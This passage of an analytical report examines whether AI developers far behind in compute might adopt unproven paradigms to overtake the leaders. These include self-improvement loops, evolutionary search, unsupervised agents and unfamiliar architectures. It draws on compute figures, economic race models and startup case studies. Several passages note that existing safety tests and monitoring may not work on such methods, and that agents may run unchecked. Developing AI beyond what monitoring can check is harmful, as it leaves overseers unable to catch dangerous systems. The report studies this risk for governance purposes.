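# Unproven AI paradigms as a way for far-behind developers to overtake

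## What it means to be far behind and to change method

An unproven AI paradigm is a way of building AI that differs from the method behind today's leading systems and that nobody has yet shown to work as well. Such methods mostly interest developers who don't have the resources for the usual one. Training and running advanced AI takes enormous computing power, or compute, and a few companies have far more of it than their rivals.

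A developer with a tenth of the compute of the leader (the developer with the most capable systems and the most compute) could copy the leader's published or guessed-at recipe, perhaps also training on the outputs of the leader's models (distillation). It could stop trying to match the leader and sell something cheaper or more specialized. Or it could bet on a method the leader isn't using, hoping it needs much less compute. Copying can narrow the gap, but a developer using the same recipe with a tenth of the resources has no obvious way to overtake the leader. A different method could, at least in principle, let it do so. Such a bet also worries people who work on AI safety, because many of their tests and monitoring tools are designed for the usual method and may not work on a new one.

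### What compute buys

The best-known expense in AI development is the final training run, the weeks or months of computation that produce a finished model. Developers also need compute for inference, which means running the model for users. But much of the money goes to experiments, including trial runs at various sizes, failed ideas and models that are never released. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated for the research group Epoch AI that final runs took 9.6% of research compute spending at OpenAI in 2024, and 12.3% and 22.6% at two much smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax. MiniMax's share drops to about 12% if one family of models, Hailuo, is excluded. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the actual computation than of the spending, because experiments tend to leave chips idle more often.

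OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute that year, including about $500 million on final training runs. A developer with a tenth of that budget could, in theory, have paid for the final training of every model OpenAI released, provided it already knew exactly what to do and ran no experiments of its own. This makes copying attractive, but a developer that wants to invent a replacement has to find out what works, which is what OpenAI spent most of the other 90% on.

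### The standard paradigm and the unproven ones

Nearly all leading systems are built the same way. Engineers start with a transformer, a kind of neural network that reads text in small pieces called tokens and learns which earlier tokens matter for predicting the next one. They pretrain it on very large datasets, mostly by having it make these predictions. Then they train it further with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards successful attempts. The standard paradigm is this method, together with the practice of improving it by adding compute.

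A method counts as an unproven paradigm if it departs from the package and nobody has shown that it works at the frontier. Improving one component of the package isn't enough. For example, the Chinese developer DeepSeek devised multi-head latent attention, which reduces the memory a transformer needs, and group relative policy optimization, a form of reinforcement learning that needs less compute. Neither is a new paradigm, because both keep the rest of the package.

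A new paradigm can also become standard. When OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, models that reason at length before answering were new. Several other labs had their own within months, some using several times less training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Such models are now part of the standard paradigm. OpenAI was among the companies with the most compute when it made this advance, which may matter for what follows.

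A developer that wants to change method has four main options. Open-ended evolutionary search generates many variants of a program or model, keeps those that do well and varies them again, with no fixed end point. In a self-improvement loop, an AI system works on building a better AI system, which then does the same. Unsupervised agents are AI systems that use tools, such as a code editor or a web browser, to pursue a goal for long stretches with no person checking their steps. Unfamiliar architectures are networks that work so differently from the usual transformer that existing methods for interpreting a model's inner workings may fail on them.

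Leading companies can take these routes too. They run agents and use their own models to speed up research, and they have more compute for it. Here, a developer changes paradigm when it makes one of these routes its main source of progress rather than a supplement to ever-larger training runs.

### How wide the gap is now

Epoch AI found that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai (also called Zhipu AI) combined, and that OpenAI spent even more. The table shows Epoch AI's underlying figures. They cover different parts of the year, so the last column scales each one to twelve months, assuming a constant rate of spending.

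| Company | Period | Research compute | Compute for running models | Total, scaled to a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | All of 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | $6.8 billion |
| MiniMax | January–September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | $240 million |
| Z.ai | January–June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | $384 million |

Individually, MiniMax had roughly a twenty-eighth of Anthropic's compute budget and Z.ai an eighteenth. The real gaps are probably somewhat smaller, since the two smaller companies' spending is likely to have grown during the year and the Anthropic numbers rest on press reports of its projections. In the rest of this report, a far-behind developer is one with about a tenth or less of the leader's compute and no realistic way to close that gap soon. Even with smaller gaps, both companies fall well within this definition.

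These figures are already out of date. A November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026 alone, growing about fourfold a year. To hold their 2025 position, MiniMax and Z.ai would together now have to spend more than $3.5 billion a year. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has committed about $50 billion for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget.

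Satellite images of data centers offer a check on the dollar figures. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied images of a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia that is probably one of the largest in China. They used the visible cooling units to estimate how much heat the campus could remove, and from that how much power its servers could draw. They inferred the likely chips from Huawei's sales. They estimated the campus's capacity at about 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a yardstick. The estimate is about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data center in Tennessee and the largest in the world, with a range of about 3% to 12%.

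The ratio looks likely to get worse. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects 141,000 H100-equivalents at the site in early 2028, a rise of about three quarters. Epoch AI also reports that the record for the largest single data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that pace held until early 2028, the record would more than quadruple and Horinger's share would fall to around 3%. A single site is only a rough stand-in for a developer, because companies spread work over several sites and Horinger probably serves many users.

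Despite gaps like these, the smaller developers' models are only months behind. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag of models whose trained parameters anyone can download. Most of the strongest come from Chinese companies. Raschka counted each model's lag from the first day a publicly available proprietary model had matched its score on a common index. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Amazon has plenty of compute, so the lag of open-weight models is an imperfect guide to how far a lack of compute sets developers back. Raschka also points out that the leading labs may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

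Other measures give other answers:

- On Epoch's broad capability index the best open-weight models have trailed by four months on average since January 2026, according to Epoch AI.
- In cyber capabilities the lag is six to seven months, by an October 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.
- *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison across 17 benchmarks, found four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't see in advance.
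- At its launch in October, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on another widely used index and trailed only Claude Opus 5.5, at 58, as Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, noted.

The private-test figure deserves some extra weight because a developer can tune a model to tests it knows, and a far-behind developer that needs customers and investors has a strong incentive to do so.

Whether the gap closes also depends on how performance is measured. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compares a developer on a fixed budget with one whose budget grows exponentially, while both benefit from better chips and algorithms. Performance P is a function of effective compute, meaning raw compute multiplied by those shared improvements. If both developers start with effective compute C, and the poorer one's grows as aᵗ and the richer one's as bᵗ, with b larger than a, the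 gap at time t is P(bᵗC) − P(aᵗC). If the measure has a ceiling, as a test scored from 0 to 100% does, the gap always shrinks to zero eventually, because the leader runs out of room to improve. If it has no ceiling, under mild conditions the gap shrinks to zero only when performance grows more slowly than the log log of effective compute, which is extremely slow.

The same ability can fall on either side of that line. Fogelson and colleagues give the example of two software engineers. One wants an AI agent to succeed more often on tasks of a fixed length, and will eventually notice little difference between a rich developer's model and a poor developer's. The other wants the agent to handle ever longer tasks, and will continue to notice a difference between the two models.

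Their formulas also help explain how a large compute gap can look small in benchmark scores. Under one standard scaling law, halving a model's error rate takes about 90 times the training compute. By the same law, a developer with identical methods and a tenth of the leader's training compute makes only about 1.4 times as many errors, so if the leader fails 10% of tasks, that developer fails about 14%.

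A lag of months still seems short. If spending grows fourfold a year, Anthropic's current rate, it takes about 20 months to rise tenfold, so a developer with a tenth of the budget should trail by roughly 20 months if only money mattered. Cheaper chips and better algorithms, which all developers share to some degree, would shorten that lag, and copying the leader presumably shortens it further. This calculation is rough because the figures above don't include Moonshot's own compute. But it suggests that a lag in capability can be small partly because of copying, and that a developer that stopped copying might end up further behind than its scores imply.

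### Three kinds of far-behind developer

MiniMax, Z.ai and Sakana AI, a Tokyo firm known for its interest in evolutionary methods, are all small companies. Such a company mainly lacks money. It can read the leaders' papers, hire their former staff and pay for access to their models, and if investors back it, it can rent more chips. It also doesn't have to overtake anyone to survive. Epoch AI raises the possibility that Chinese developers are aiming for a different balance of capability and price rather than the top of the rankings.

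A country short of chips has a different problem that money alone won't solve. China has plenty of energy and many researchers, but US export controls limit both the chips it can buy and how fast it can learn to make its own. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (November 2026), puts US compute capacity at roughly seven times China's and the American lead at six to nine months. The gap in domestic production is larger. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce roughly 1/25 as much total compute as Nvidia. China can also rent computing power abroad or smuggle chips in, but if those channels close, the gap in compute capacity will widen toward the gap in production. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that export controls and a crackdown on distillation could leave Chinese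 models up to nine months behind.

By Wang's figure, China as a whole has slightly too many chips to count as far behind, although companies like MiniMax and Z.ai are clearly far behind. A government could narrow the gap by pooling its companies' chips in one project, which no small company can do.

The remaining case is a hypothetical secret project under an international ban on advanced AI development, of the kind some AI safety researchers have proposed. The leader would be an officially sanctioned project, if the ban allowed one. The secret project would be limited mainly by the need to stay hidden. Chips, electricity and specialists all leave traces, and if outside analysts can estimate a data center's computing capacity from its cooling equipment, a large project would be hard to hide. It couldn't openly buy access to the newest models or hire well-known researchers, and researchers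 might stop publishing work on frontier methods. But it could start from open-weight models that people had downloaded before the ban. Nobody can say how far behind this developer would be, because that would depend on how many chips it managed to hide.

These differences affect the choice of method. A small company may go bankrupt if it bets on an unproven paradigm and fails, while a government can survive several failures. The secret project may have less choice than either, because the usual method, ever-larger training runs, is also the most likely to expose it.

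### Would they switch, and would it be worse?

Whether far-behind developers would change method depends on what they still gain from copying, what a new method would cost to try, and whether they want to overtake the leader. Evidence on this comes from what companies have done with limited compute.

Whether developers would change method is a poor guide to whether the change would be worse for everyone else. Many might switch to an unproven method that never produces anything capable enough to hurt anyone. Another method might be very dangerous if it worked, yet attract no developers because copying would serve them better.

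"Worse" also needs a comparison, and the natural one is with the same developer copying the leader. Copying would give it a system broadly like those that safety researchers already study, some months after the leader had one. People easily confuse how likely an unproven paradigm is to yield a capable system with how much harm that system would do. A low chance of success reduces the expected harm, but it doesn't make a successful system any safer. The developer could also cause harm without overtaking the leader, because a system that only matched last year's frontier could still do damage if the developer had no working way to monitor it.

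## Why a far-behind developer might stop copying the leader

Epoch AI describes three ways a developer short of compute can try to get more out of what it has: invent better algorithms and improve data faster than richer rivals, replicate the innovations those rivals have already made, or train on the outputs of their models. The last two are forms of copying, so only the first offers a real chance to overtake. Still, a developer that gets close to the frontier by copying would need a smaller invention to pass it.

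To overtake a richer leader, a far-behind developer needs a method that helps it much more than it helps the leader. If both get twice as much out of every chip, a tenfold gap between them stays tenfold.

### What copying can and can't do

Replication can be fast, but the leader keeps advancing in the meantime. Within seven months of the release of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, a small academic team had built something fairly close to it from little public information. Their system, RoseTTAFold, scored about 80% on an accuracy measure where AlphaFold 2 scored 90%, and used roughly half the compute. Even a developer that understood a new method on the day it came out would need perhaps three months for its own training run.

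Training on the leader's outputs probably helps more. Epoch AI guesses, on patchy evidence, that it can cut the compute a developer needs by several times. It also takes little data. DeepSeek transferred much of its R1 reasoning model's ability to smaller models with around 4 billion tokens of text. If Anthropic's allegations are right, MiniMax may have collected about 100 billion tokens from Anthropic's Claude. But smaller copies perform worse. On a set of competition math problems, R1 scored 79.8%, a copy with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. The leader can also keep its best models private. And a developer that wants strong reasoning across many kinds of task probably has to do its own large-scale reinforcement learning.

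If training on the leader's outputs cut the compute a developer needed by a factor of four, a tenfold compute gap would act like a 2.5-fold gap. That would help a lot, but the developer would still be behind.

A far-behind developer's remaining option is to invent its own methods. Scarce compute pushes developers toward risky ideas that save compute, and a leader has more to lose from trying one because its training runs are many times larger. Epoch AI nonetheless doubts that poorer developers have the advantage in inventing. Testing ideas takes compute, and some inventions save more compute the more of it a developer uses. Leaders can also pay researchers about twice as much, even after adjusting for the cost of living. Junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. OpenAI and Google, both rich in compute, developed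 modern transformer language models, scaling laws and reasoning models.

Epoch AI grants that none of these inventions may have needed much compute to come up with, but replies that companies with a lot of compute came up with them anyway. This record is weaker evidence about unproven paradigms, because all three inventions belong to the standard one. Methods that work best with huge amounts of compute will tend to come from the companies that have it, so the record shows little about where methods that need far less will come from.

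### How a worse technology can put the laggard ahead

A laggard might also get ahead without being better at inventing, if the leader had no reason to use a new method when it first appeared. Brezis, Krugman and Tsiddon used this idea in *Leapfrogging in International Competition* (1993) to explain why economic leadership passed from the Netherlands to Britain and later to the United States.

Their model has two countries, Britain and America, with workforces of equal size. Both produce food equally well. In manufacturing, a country's productivity A(K) depends on its experience K, the total amount it has ever made with a given technology. Productivity rises with experience, but more and more slowly. Experience stays inside a country because know-how passes mostly through personal contact. The story then runs as follows:

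1. Britain starts with more experience, so it makes the manufactured goods and America makes food. British wages are higher. If consumers everywhere spend a share μ of their income on manufactures, British wages are μ/(1 − μ) times American ones. With μ at 75%, they are three times as high.
2. Britain keeps learning and America doesn't, so Britain's lead grows.
3. A new technology arrives. It is better than the old one for anyone with equal experience of both, but a beginner using it produces less than an expert using the old one. In symbols, A₂(0) < A₁(K). No British firm gains by adopting it.
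4. American firms pay a third of British wages. For them the new technology is profitable if it is more than a third as productive as Britain's old one.
5. America gains experience quickly, because learning is fastest at the start, while Britain has little left to learn from the old technology. If the new one is good enough, America overtakes and the two countries swap roles.

British firms keep the old technology even if they all foresee this. Experience benefits the whole country rather than the firm that pays for it, so each firm does better by waiting until the new technology has become cheaper. As a result, no British firm adopts it first.

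Some of this fits AI well. The leaders have spent years tuning transformers, so a young architecture will usually look worse by comparison, whatever its long-run potential. The model assumes that the new technology has more potential than the old one, but whether that is true of any unproven AI paradigm is an open question.

Brezis and colleagues also require that experience with the old technology be of little use with the new one. This condition fits AI less well, because data, test suites and engineers who can keep a large cluster running would be useful for most new methods. Open-ended search and self-improvement loops often use existing models as components, so a leader could start with better components.

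Cheap labor is also a poor parallel. Chinese developers do pay their researchers less, but compute is the scarce input, and a far-behind developer gets no discount on it. Export controls may even make it pay more for compute. What the laggard gives up is a closer parallel. America loses little by trying the new technology because it was only making food, and a developer whose copied models earn little also loses little by trying something else.

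The least realistic assumption is that the leader stays passive. An AI company keeps most of what it learns, so it has no reason to wait for others to go first. It can put a small team on the new method while everyone else continues with the old one, and it can copy a rival's method once it sees that it works. Brezis and colleagues note that economists get mixed results when they model firms that own what they learn. A monopolist that knows exactly what is coming will innovate before its challengers do. If the outcome is uncertain, it may try less hard than they do, because a new product partly replaces profits it already earns. But OpenAI spends heavily on experiments, which suggests it isn't content to rely on profits from an old invention.

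### What odds would justify the switch

A laggard can have good reason to switch even if it will probably fail. Suppose copying is worth L to the developer, overtaking the leader is worth W, and trying an unproven paradigm and failing is worth F. If the chance of overtaking is p, switching is worth pW + (1 − p)F on average. That is more than L when

p > (L − F)/(W − F).

The table works this out for some made-up payoffs.

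| Situation | W | L | F | Switching pays if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second place is worth a tenth of first | 100 | 10 | 0 | 10% |
| Second place is worth almost nothing | 100 | 1 | 0 | 1% |
| Failure leaves a company with debts | 100 | 10 | −10 | 18% |
| A government can go back to copying after a failure | 100 | 10 | 8 | 2% |

The chance of success a developer should require before trying an unproven paradigm depends heavily on the value of copying the leader. A developer that thinks the first company to build very advanced AI will take everything would gain little by copying, so it should accept a 1% chance of success, while one that expects a market with room for several companies should want something closer to 10%. A ban on advanced AI could also lower the value of copying by making it harder or illegal.

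For now, L seems well above zero for Chinese companies. According to Epoch AI, several of the most used language models on OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many companies' models, are Chinese. OpenRouter's figures overstate their popularity, since most people who use Claude don't go through it. Still, a company that can sell a cheaper model some months behind the frontier could lose that business if it stopped copying the leader.

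It's also easy to overestimate p, because the method has to work and the developer has to pass the leader before the leader adopts it. If the method has a 10% chance of working and the developer then has a one in three chance of getting ahead in time, p is about 3%. That is enough to justify trying the method if second place is worthless, but not if second place is worth a tenth as much as first.

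Small bets are much easier to justify than a full switch. Suppose a developer puts a tenth of its budget into an unproven method, and this lowers the value of its copying from 10 to 9.5. If the bet fails, it still has the 9.5, so it needs only about a 0.6% chance of overtaking. A tenth of an already small budget may not give it even that chance. Still, many more developers will probably make small bets on unproven paradigms than will make one their main source of progress.

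### Choosing a different method on purpose

L is fixed in the inequality, but what a developer can get from the usual method may depend on how far behind the developer is. *Two Ways to the Top* (Andrews, 2016) models two firms competing to make the better product. With the "standard" method, each unit of research effort costs the follower more the further it falls behind, because it first has to master what the leader knows. The "crazy" method succeeds less often, but its cost doesn't depend on the gap. A single success with either method puts the follower in front.

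Once the gap is large enough, the follower switches to the crazy method and keeps using it until it succeeds. The gap may have to be very large. If the crazy method succeeds a fifth as often for the same effort, the model implies that the standard method must cost more than five times as much per unit of effort before switching is worthwhile.

Andrews's example is the search for materials that conduct electricity without resistance at higher temperatures. In the 1980s most researchers expected to find them among organic compounds. Bednorz and Müller, at an IBM laboratory in Zurich, weren't experts in organic compounds, and becoming experts would have taken a lot of time. They tried metal oxides called perovskites instead and beat the previous temperature record by a wide margin.

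This is probably the closest model to the choice a far-behind AI developer faces, but it leaves out cheap copying. Reaching the frontier with ever-larger training runs gets more expensive as the leader spends more, but training on the leader's outputs need not, because those outputs become better training data as the leader's AI improves. So the model fits a developer determined to overtake the leader better than one content to follow.

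Copying also makes it harder to overtake the leader, because the two developers tend to succeed and fail together. In *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect*, Cabral (2000) studied a race in which two firms have fixed budgets and choose only which of two research paths to take. Both succeed or both fail if they take the same path, but their outcomes are independent if they take different paths.

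Suppose one path works 50% of the time and the other 45%. If both firms take the better path, the gap never changes. If the laggard takes the worse one, it has a 22.5% chance of gaining a step on the leader and a 27.5% chance of losing one. A laggard that is far enough behind prefers these odds to staying where it is, and in Cabral's model it chooses the worse path more often than not. Switching can therefore be the right choice for a developer even though it widens the gap on average.

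The result holds only if the two paths are about equally promising. When one is much better, both firms take it, so if the standard AI paradigm is far ahead of every alternative, wanting to be different from the leader isn't much of a reason to leave it. The assumption that firms on the same path have exactly the same luck is also an exaggeration for AI, where two developers with the same recipe but different amounts of compute will get different results.

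### Whether falling behind makes developers reckless

Researchers have paid more attention to a related choice, whether a laggard cuts corners on safety. Their results seem to conflict.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), models two states racing to deploy a risky technology. Each state has one of three levels of knowledge and may move up a level by chance in each period. It can wait or deploy a version of the technology that its knowledge allows. A more capable version is more likely to win the race, but a state that pushes to the limit of its knowledge is also more likely to cause a disaster that hurts both sides. Only a state at the top level can deploy without risk. The winner gets 0, the loser gets −e, and both get −1 if there is a disaster. The number e stands for enmity, or how much each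 side hates to lose, and it lies between 0 and 1, so a disaster is always worse than losing.

The switching inequality gives a simplified version of their result. Suppose a laggard is certain to lose if it waits. Then L is −e, W is 0 and F is −1, so gambling is worthwhile only if the laggard would win more than a share 1 − e of the gambles that end the race. If e is 0.8, that share is 20%. A fairly capable laggard, with a 40% chance of winning and a 10% chance of causing a disaster, would win four out of five such gambles, so it gambles. A weak laggard with the same chance of disaster but only a 1% chance of winning would win one in eleven, so it waits. If e were only 0.1, the required share would be 90% and even the capable laggard would wait.

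In the full model, a laggard can also catch up by waiting, which complicates the thresholds, but the pattern is similar. *Safety Not Guaranteed* mainly finds that a laggard that is weak or only moderately hostile uses a risky technology only if it catches up, while a highly hostile one closer to the leader gambles. This also holds when a disaster harms only the state that causes it. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, likewise note that states that learn they are far behind may give up the race, which lowers the risk.

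An experiment with human players seems to suggest the opposite. For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people online; 340 finished and 338 entered the main analysis. Players competed in pairs, each running an imaginary company. In every round they chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after each further round. The winner got a prize worth £2. Unsafe choices raised the risk that a player who won or tied would lose all their earnings from the race. For someone who always chose Unsafe, that risk reached 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

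The predictions the researchers registered in advance failed. Players chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time at both 60% and 90%. Their willingness to take risks in a separate gambling task didn't predict what they did in the race. The finding about falling behind comes from analyses the researchers did afterward.

In those analyses, the opponent's last move was the best predictor of a player's choice. For a player at an average position who had just played Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just played Unsafe. Position had a smaller effect. When both players had just played Safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a third (p = 0.048), which would raise a 56% chance of choosing Unsafe to about 63%. Without an adjustment for the player's first move, the effect of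 position was smaller and no longer statistically significant (p = 0.113).

The link between a player's position and choosing Unsafe also depended on the previous round. After a player's own Unsafe choice, the estimate changes sign, and players who were ahead were, if anything, more likely to choose Unsafe again. A simpler regression that averages over these situations also links being ahead with slightly more Unsafe play, though not at the usual level of significance. Since players got ahead or fell behind partly through their own choices, Fernández Domingos and Han warn against reading the associations as cause and effect. The paper's title claims much more than this evidence supports.

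Even taken at face value, the experiment conflicts with the GovAI model less than it appears to. Players who lost the race kept their earnings however many risks they had taken, so those who expected to lose risked little by choosing Unsafe. But in GovAI's model, a failed gamble can leave the laggard much worse off than simply losing the race. The players were also never far behind in the sense that matters here, because one round could open a gap of at most half a step and both players could always move equally fast. They were more like the close and capable laggard in GovAI's model, which also gambles.

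Evidence from sports suggests that risk-taking can rise and then fall with distance from the top. Professional weightlifters announce how much they will try to lift, so researchers can measure how ambitious each attempt is. In *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments*, Genakos and Pagliero found that athletes just behind the leaders took greater risks. An earlier version of the study, *Risk taking and performance in multistage tournaments*, found that risk-taking peaked at about sixth place and that athletes ranked lower made safer choices.

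In other models, the player who is far behind takes the most risk. *R&D Competition when Firms Choose Variance* (Cabral, 2003) gives conditions under which the leader picks a safe technology and the laggard picks a risky one because the laggard has nothing to lose. *Dynamic Competition with Choice of Variance* (Cabral and Anderson) also finds that patient players take risks when they are far enough behind. Neither model includes a disaster worse than losing. An AI company that is far behind and close to bankruptcy may have nothing to lose, but a government that is far behind and believes a failed project could kill its own citizens would have a lot to lose.

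In both the GovAI model and the experiment, the laggard can be less careful with a technology but can't try a different one. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) is a newer model of companies racing to build human-level AI, and they too choose only between speed and safety. A developer could copy the leader's model and skip the safety tests, or switch to evolutionary search and test every result carefully. Evidence that laggards cut corners would make us expect more careless copying, but we couldn't use it to predict whether they are about to change paradigm.

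## What developers with less compute have done so far

Sakana AI says scarce compute is pushing it toward unproven paradigms. In June 2026, the Tokyo company announced a lab devoted to self-improvement loops, which it calls recursive self-improvement. "We must leapfrog the current paradigm," the company wrote, arguing that Japan can't lead the world by building ever-larger models.

Japan has a lot of compute by world standards but little compared with the biggest cloud companies, so Sakana calls compute-efficient self-improvement "not a preference but a structural necessity". The lab wants its systems to learn as much as possible from each trial, so that a national budget could pay for the whole process. Sakana compares this with Japanese manufacturers, who had few natural resources and succeeded by constantly improving how their factories worked.

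Sakana would first build models designed to act as agents. Those models would then do research by themselves, and later write and test the code of the models they run on. In the last stage, countries and institutions that could never afford the largest clusters would build their own advanced AI, and self-improvement would be a public good rather than a "winner-take-all asset". A developer that wanted only to overtake everyone else would probably describe a different last stage. If Sakana expects room for many developers, it could benefit even from second place, so it has less reason to bet on an approach that is unlikely to work.

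It isn't clear that Sakana's interest in this research began with a shortage of compute. It had already spent two years on AI that improves AI, beginning in 2024 with a language model that invented a new way to train language models. Sakana also counts on support from Japan's national strategy for AI infrastructure, so it has an incentive to present its research interests as a national necessity. And it didn't switch approaches in the strict sense, because it never tried to match the leaders' training runs.

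It is also unclear how much compute the approach saves. One of Sakana's agents finished ahead of 804 human contestants in a programming competition. Sakana first attributes this partly to "massive inference-time scaling" (using a lot of computation while the model runs), but later writes that the agent won "not by burning more inference". Sakana's evolutionary systems also rely on large language models to propose changes, so the compute behind them includes pretraining done by other developers.

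### Startups that chose a different method from the start

Recursive also works on self-improvement, but it wants a lot of compute. It had fewer than 30 employees and no product when it announced $650 million in funding at a valuation of $4.65 billion, according to The Next Web's *A four-month-old startup just raised $650 million to build AI* (2026). Its system proposes ideas, runs experiments, checks the results and uses them to choose the next experiment. The company says it chose self-improvement because it is the "fastest path to superintelligence", as quoted in The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million*. One of its main investors is GV, Google's venture capital arm, whose *Recursive Superintelligence* presents the method as a complement to pretraining rather than a replacement.

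In July, Recursive agreed to spend $410 million over several years on computing from Amazon Web Services. Amazon's *Recursive signs $410 million multi-year collaboration with AWS to scale self-improving AI* (2026) quotes an Amazon executive, Jason Bennett, as saying that self-improving AI "creates a compounding demand for compute" because every round of research generates the next experiment. Bennett has a commercial interest in saying this, but Recursive's own plan to run its research at very large scale supports the claim. If the claim is right, self-improvement is a poor way around a shortage of compute. The deal is also small by the leaders' standards, since Anthropic was spending that much about every four days in the third quarter of 2026.

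AMI Labs and Ineffable Intelligence want to replace more of the standard paradigm. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, started AMI after leaving Meta and raised $1.03 billion at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the new money, according to Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun's New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). AMI trains mainly on visual data rather than text, because language models seem poorly suited to the physical world. AMI says its models "predict how situations evolve, and how actions lead to consequences", according to *AI godfather raises S$1.3 billion for startup* from EDB, Singapore's economic development agency. *Yann LeCun's AMI Raises $1BN Seed Round* (Patience, 2026) notes that AMI is aiming at industry, robotics and healthcare, where the limits of language models matter most.

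David Silver, who led the development of the Go-playing program AlphaGo at Google DeepMind, founded Ineffable in London. Its system is meant to learn everything from the consequences of its own actions in an environment built to train it. Huang and Lin, whose venture capital firm Sequoia invested in Ineffable, sum up the method in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* as "No pre-training. No imitation." The hope is that such a system could discover things people don't know. The method also seems to need a lot of compute. NVIDIA, which is designing infrastructure with Ineffable, describes learning by trial and error as a way to "convert computation into new knowledge".

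Flapping Airplanes comes closer to betting on scarcity, because it wants AI to learn from far less data. It estimates that people are 100,000 to 1,000,000 times more data-efficient than current models. According to The Decoder's *Two startups want to replace how AI learns*, the company raised an initial $180 million and may abandon gradient descent, the method nearly all neural networks use to learn from their errors. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B* that it raised another $1 billion in October, at a $6 billion valuation, to train AI with less data and compute.

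Noeri has a more modest goal. Two Stanford professors, Yejin Choi and Carlos Guestrin, founded it this year and have raised $110 million. Its AI studies how a company works, then changes the instructions, tools and choice of model for each task, and sometimes the models themselves. A person approves every change. Guestrin gives cost as the reason, since customers now have to choose between an expensive top model and a cheaper one that does worse work. Dina (2026), in *Stanford professors' AI lab Noeri launches with $110m, backed by Nvidia*, adds that the system works with both closed and open-weight models. Noeri therefore benefits when the leaders' models improve and doesn't need to overtake them.

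All five companies look far behind in compute. Recursive, AMI, Flapping Airplanes and Noeri together raised about $3 billion in these rounds, which is less than a month of Anthropic's recent spending. But several of them seem to be short of compute because they chose an unproven method, rather than the reverse. LeCun and Silver left companies with enormous amounts of compute to pursue methods they believed in, and so did some of Recursive's founders, who include former research leaders from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta.

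Scarce compute may still have influenced which companies got funded. A new company can't raise tens of billions of dollars a year to repeat what OpenAI does, so investors have little reason to back one unless it offers something else. GV's *Better Wings*, which makes the case for investing in Flapping Airplanes, criticizes the industry's "scale orthodoxy" for turning research into an arms race. If this explanation is right, researchers with unusual beliefs would exist anyway, but the cost of copying the leader is why they are the ones who get to start companies.

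The funding also makes it seem less likely that the leaders will be caught by surprise. Google's venture arm has invested in both Recursive and Flapping Airplanes, and Nvidia, which sells chips to nearly every AI developer, has backed Recursive, AMI and Noeri. Investing in a startup doesn't give them its methods, but they will probably notice early if one of those methods works.

### Belief and chip shortages in China

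The Chinese state supports alternatives to language models. *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models*, a January 2025 report by Hannas, Chang and colleagues for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), collected the views of prominent Chinese scientists. Many doubted that language models alone would lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks. Zhu Songchun, who directs a Beijing institute devoted to AGI, compared China's work on language models to climbing Mount Everest when the goal is to reach the moon. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences is working with spiking neural networks, which imitate the timed pulses of brain cells.

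Compute is only one of their complaints. Zheng Qinghua, president of Tongji University, objects that language models consume too much data and computing power, reason poorly, and don't know when they are wrong. The criticism of their reasoning is weaker now, because models have become much better at it since developers began training them to reason at length. Hannas and colleagues also suspect a political motive. A language model's inner workings are hard to inspect and its answers are hard to censor, while Zhu proposes AI that acts on built-in values, which might suit the Chinese government better.

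The evidence that Chinese researchers are leaving language models is weaker than the quotations suggest. The CSET team selected 24 of 63 papers that address the models' shortcomings, but several of the 24 try to improve language models rather than replace them. Tang Jie, the founder of Z.ai, and Yang Zhilin, who later co-founded Moonshot, helped write one of these, on controlling the text that language models generate. Official plans are also mixed. In a 2023 policy on general AI, Beijing's city government devoted four of the five items in the relevant section to large models and their supporting systems, and the fifth to "new paths" such as brain-inspired AI.

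Support for one of those paths has grown since. Embodied AI learns by acting in the physical world, or in a simulation of it, usually through a robot. Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *China's Embodied AI*, a second CSET report from December, trace its rise through official documents:

- In October 2024, China's national standards library published a scale for grading embodied AI, with AGI as the highest grade.
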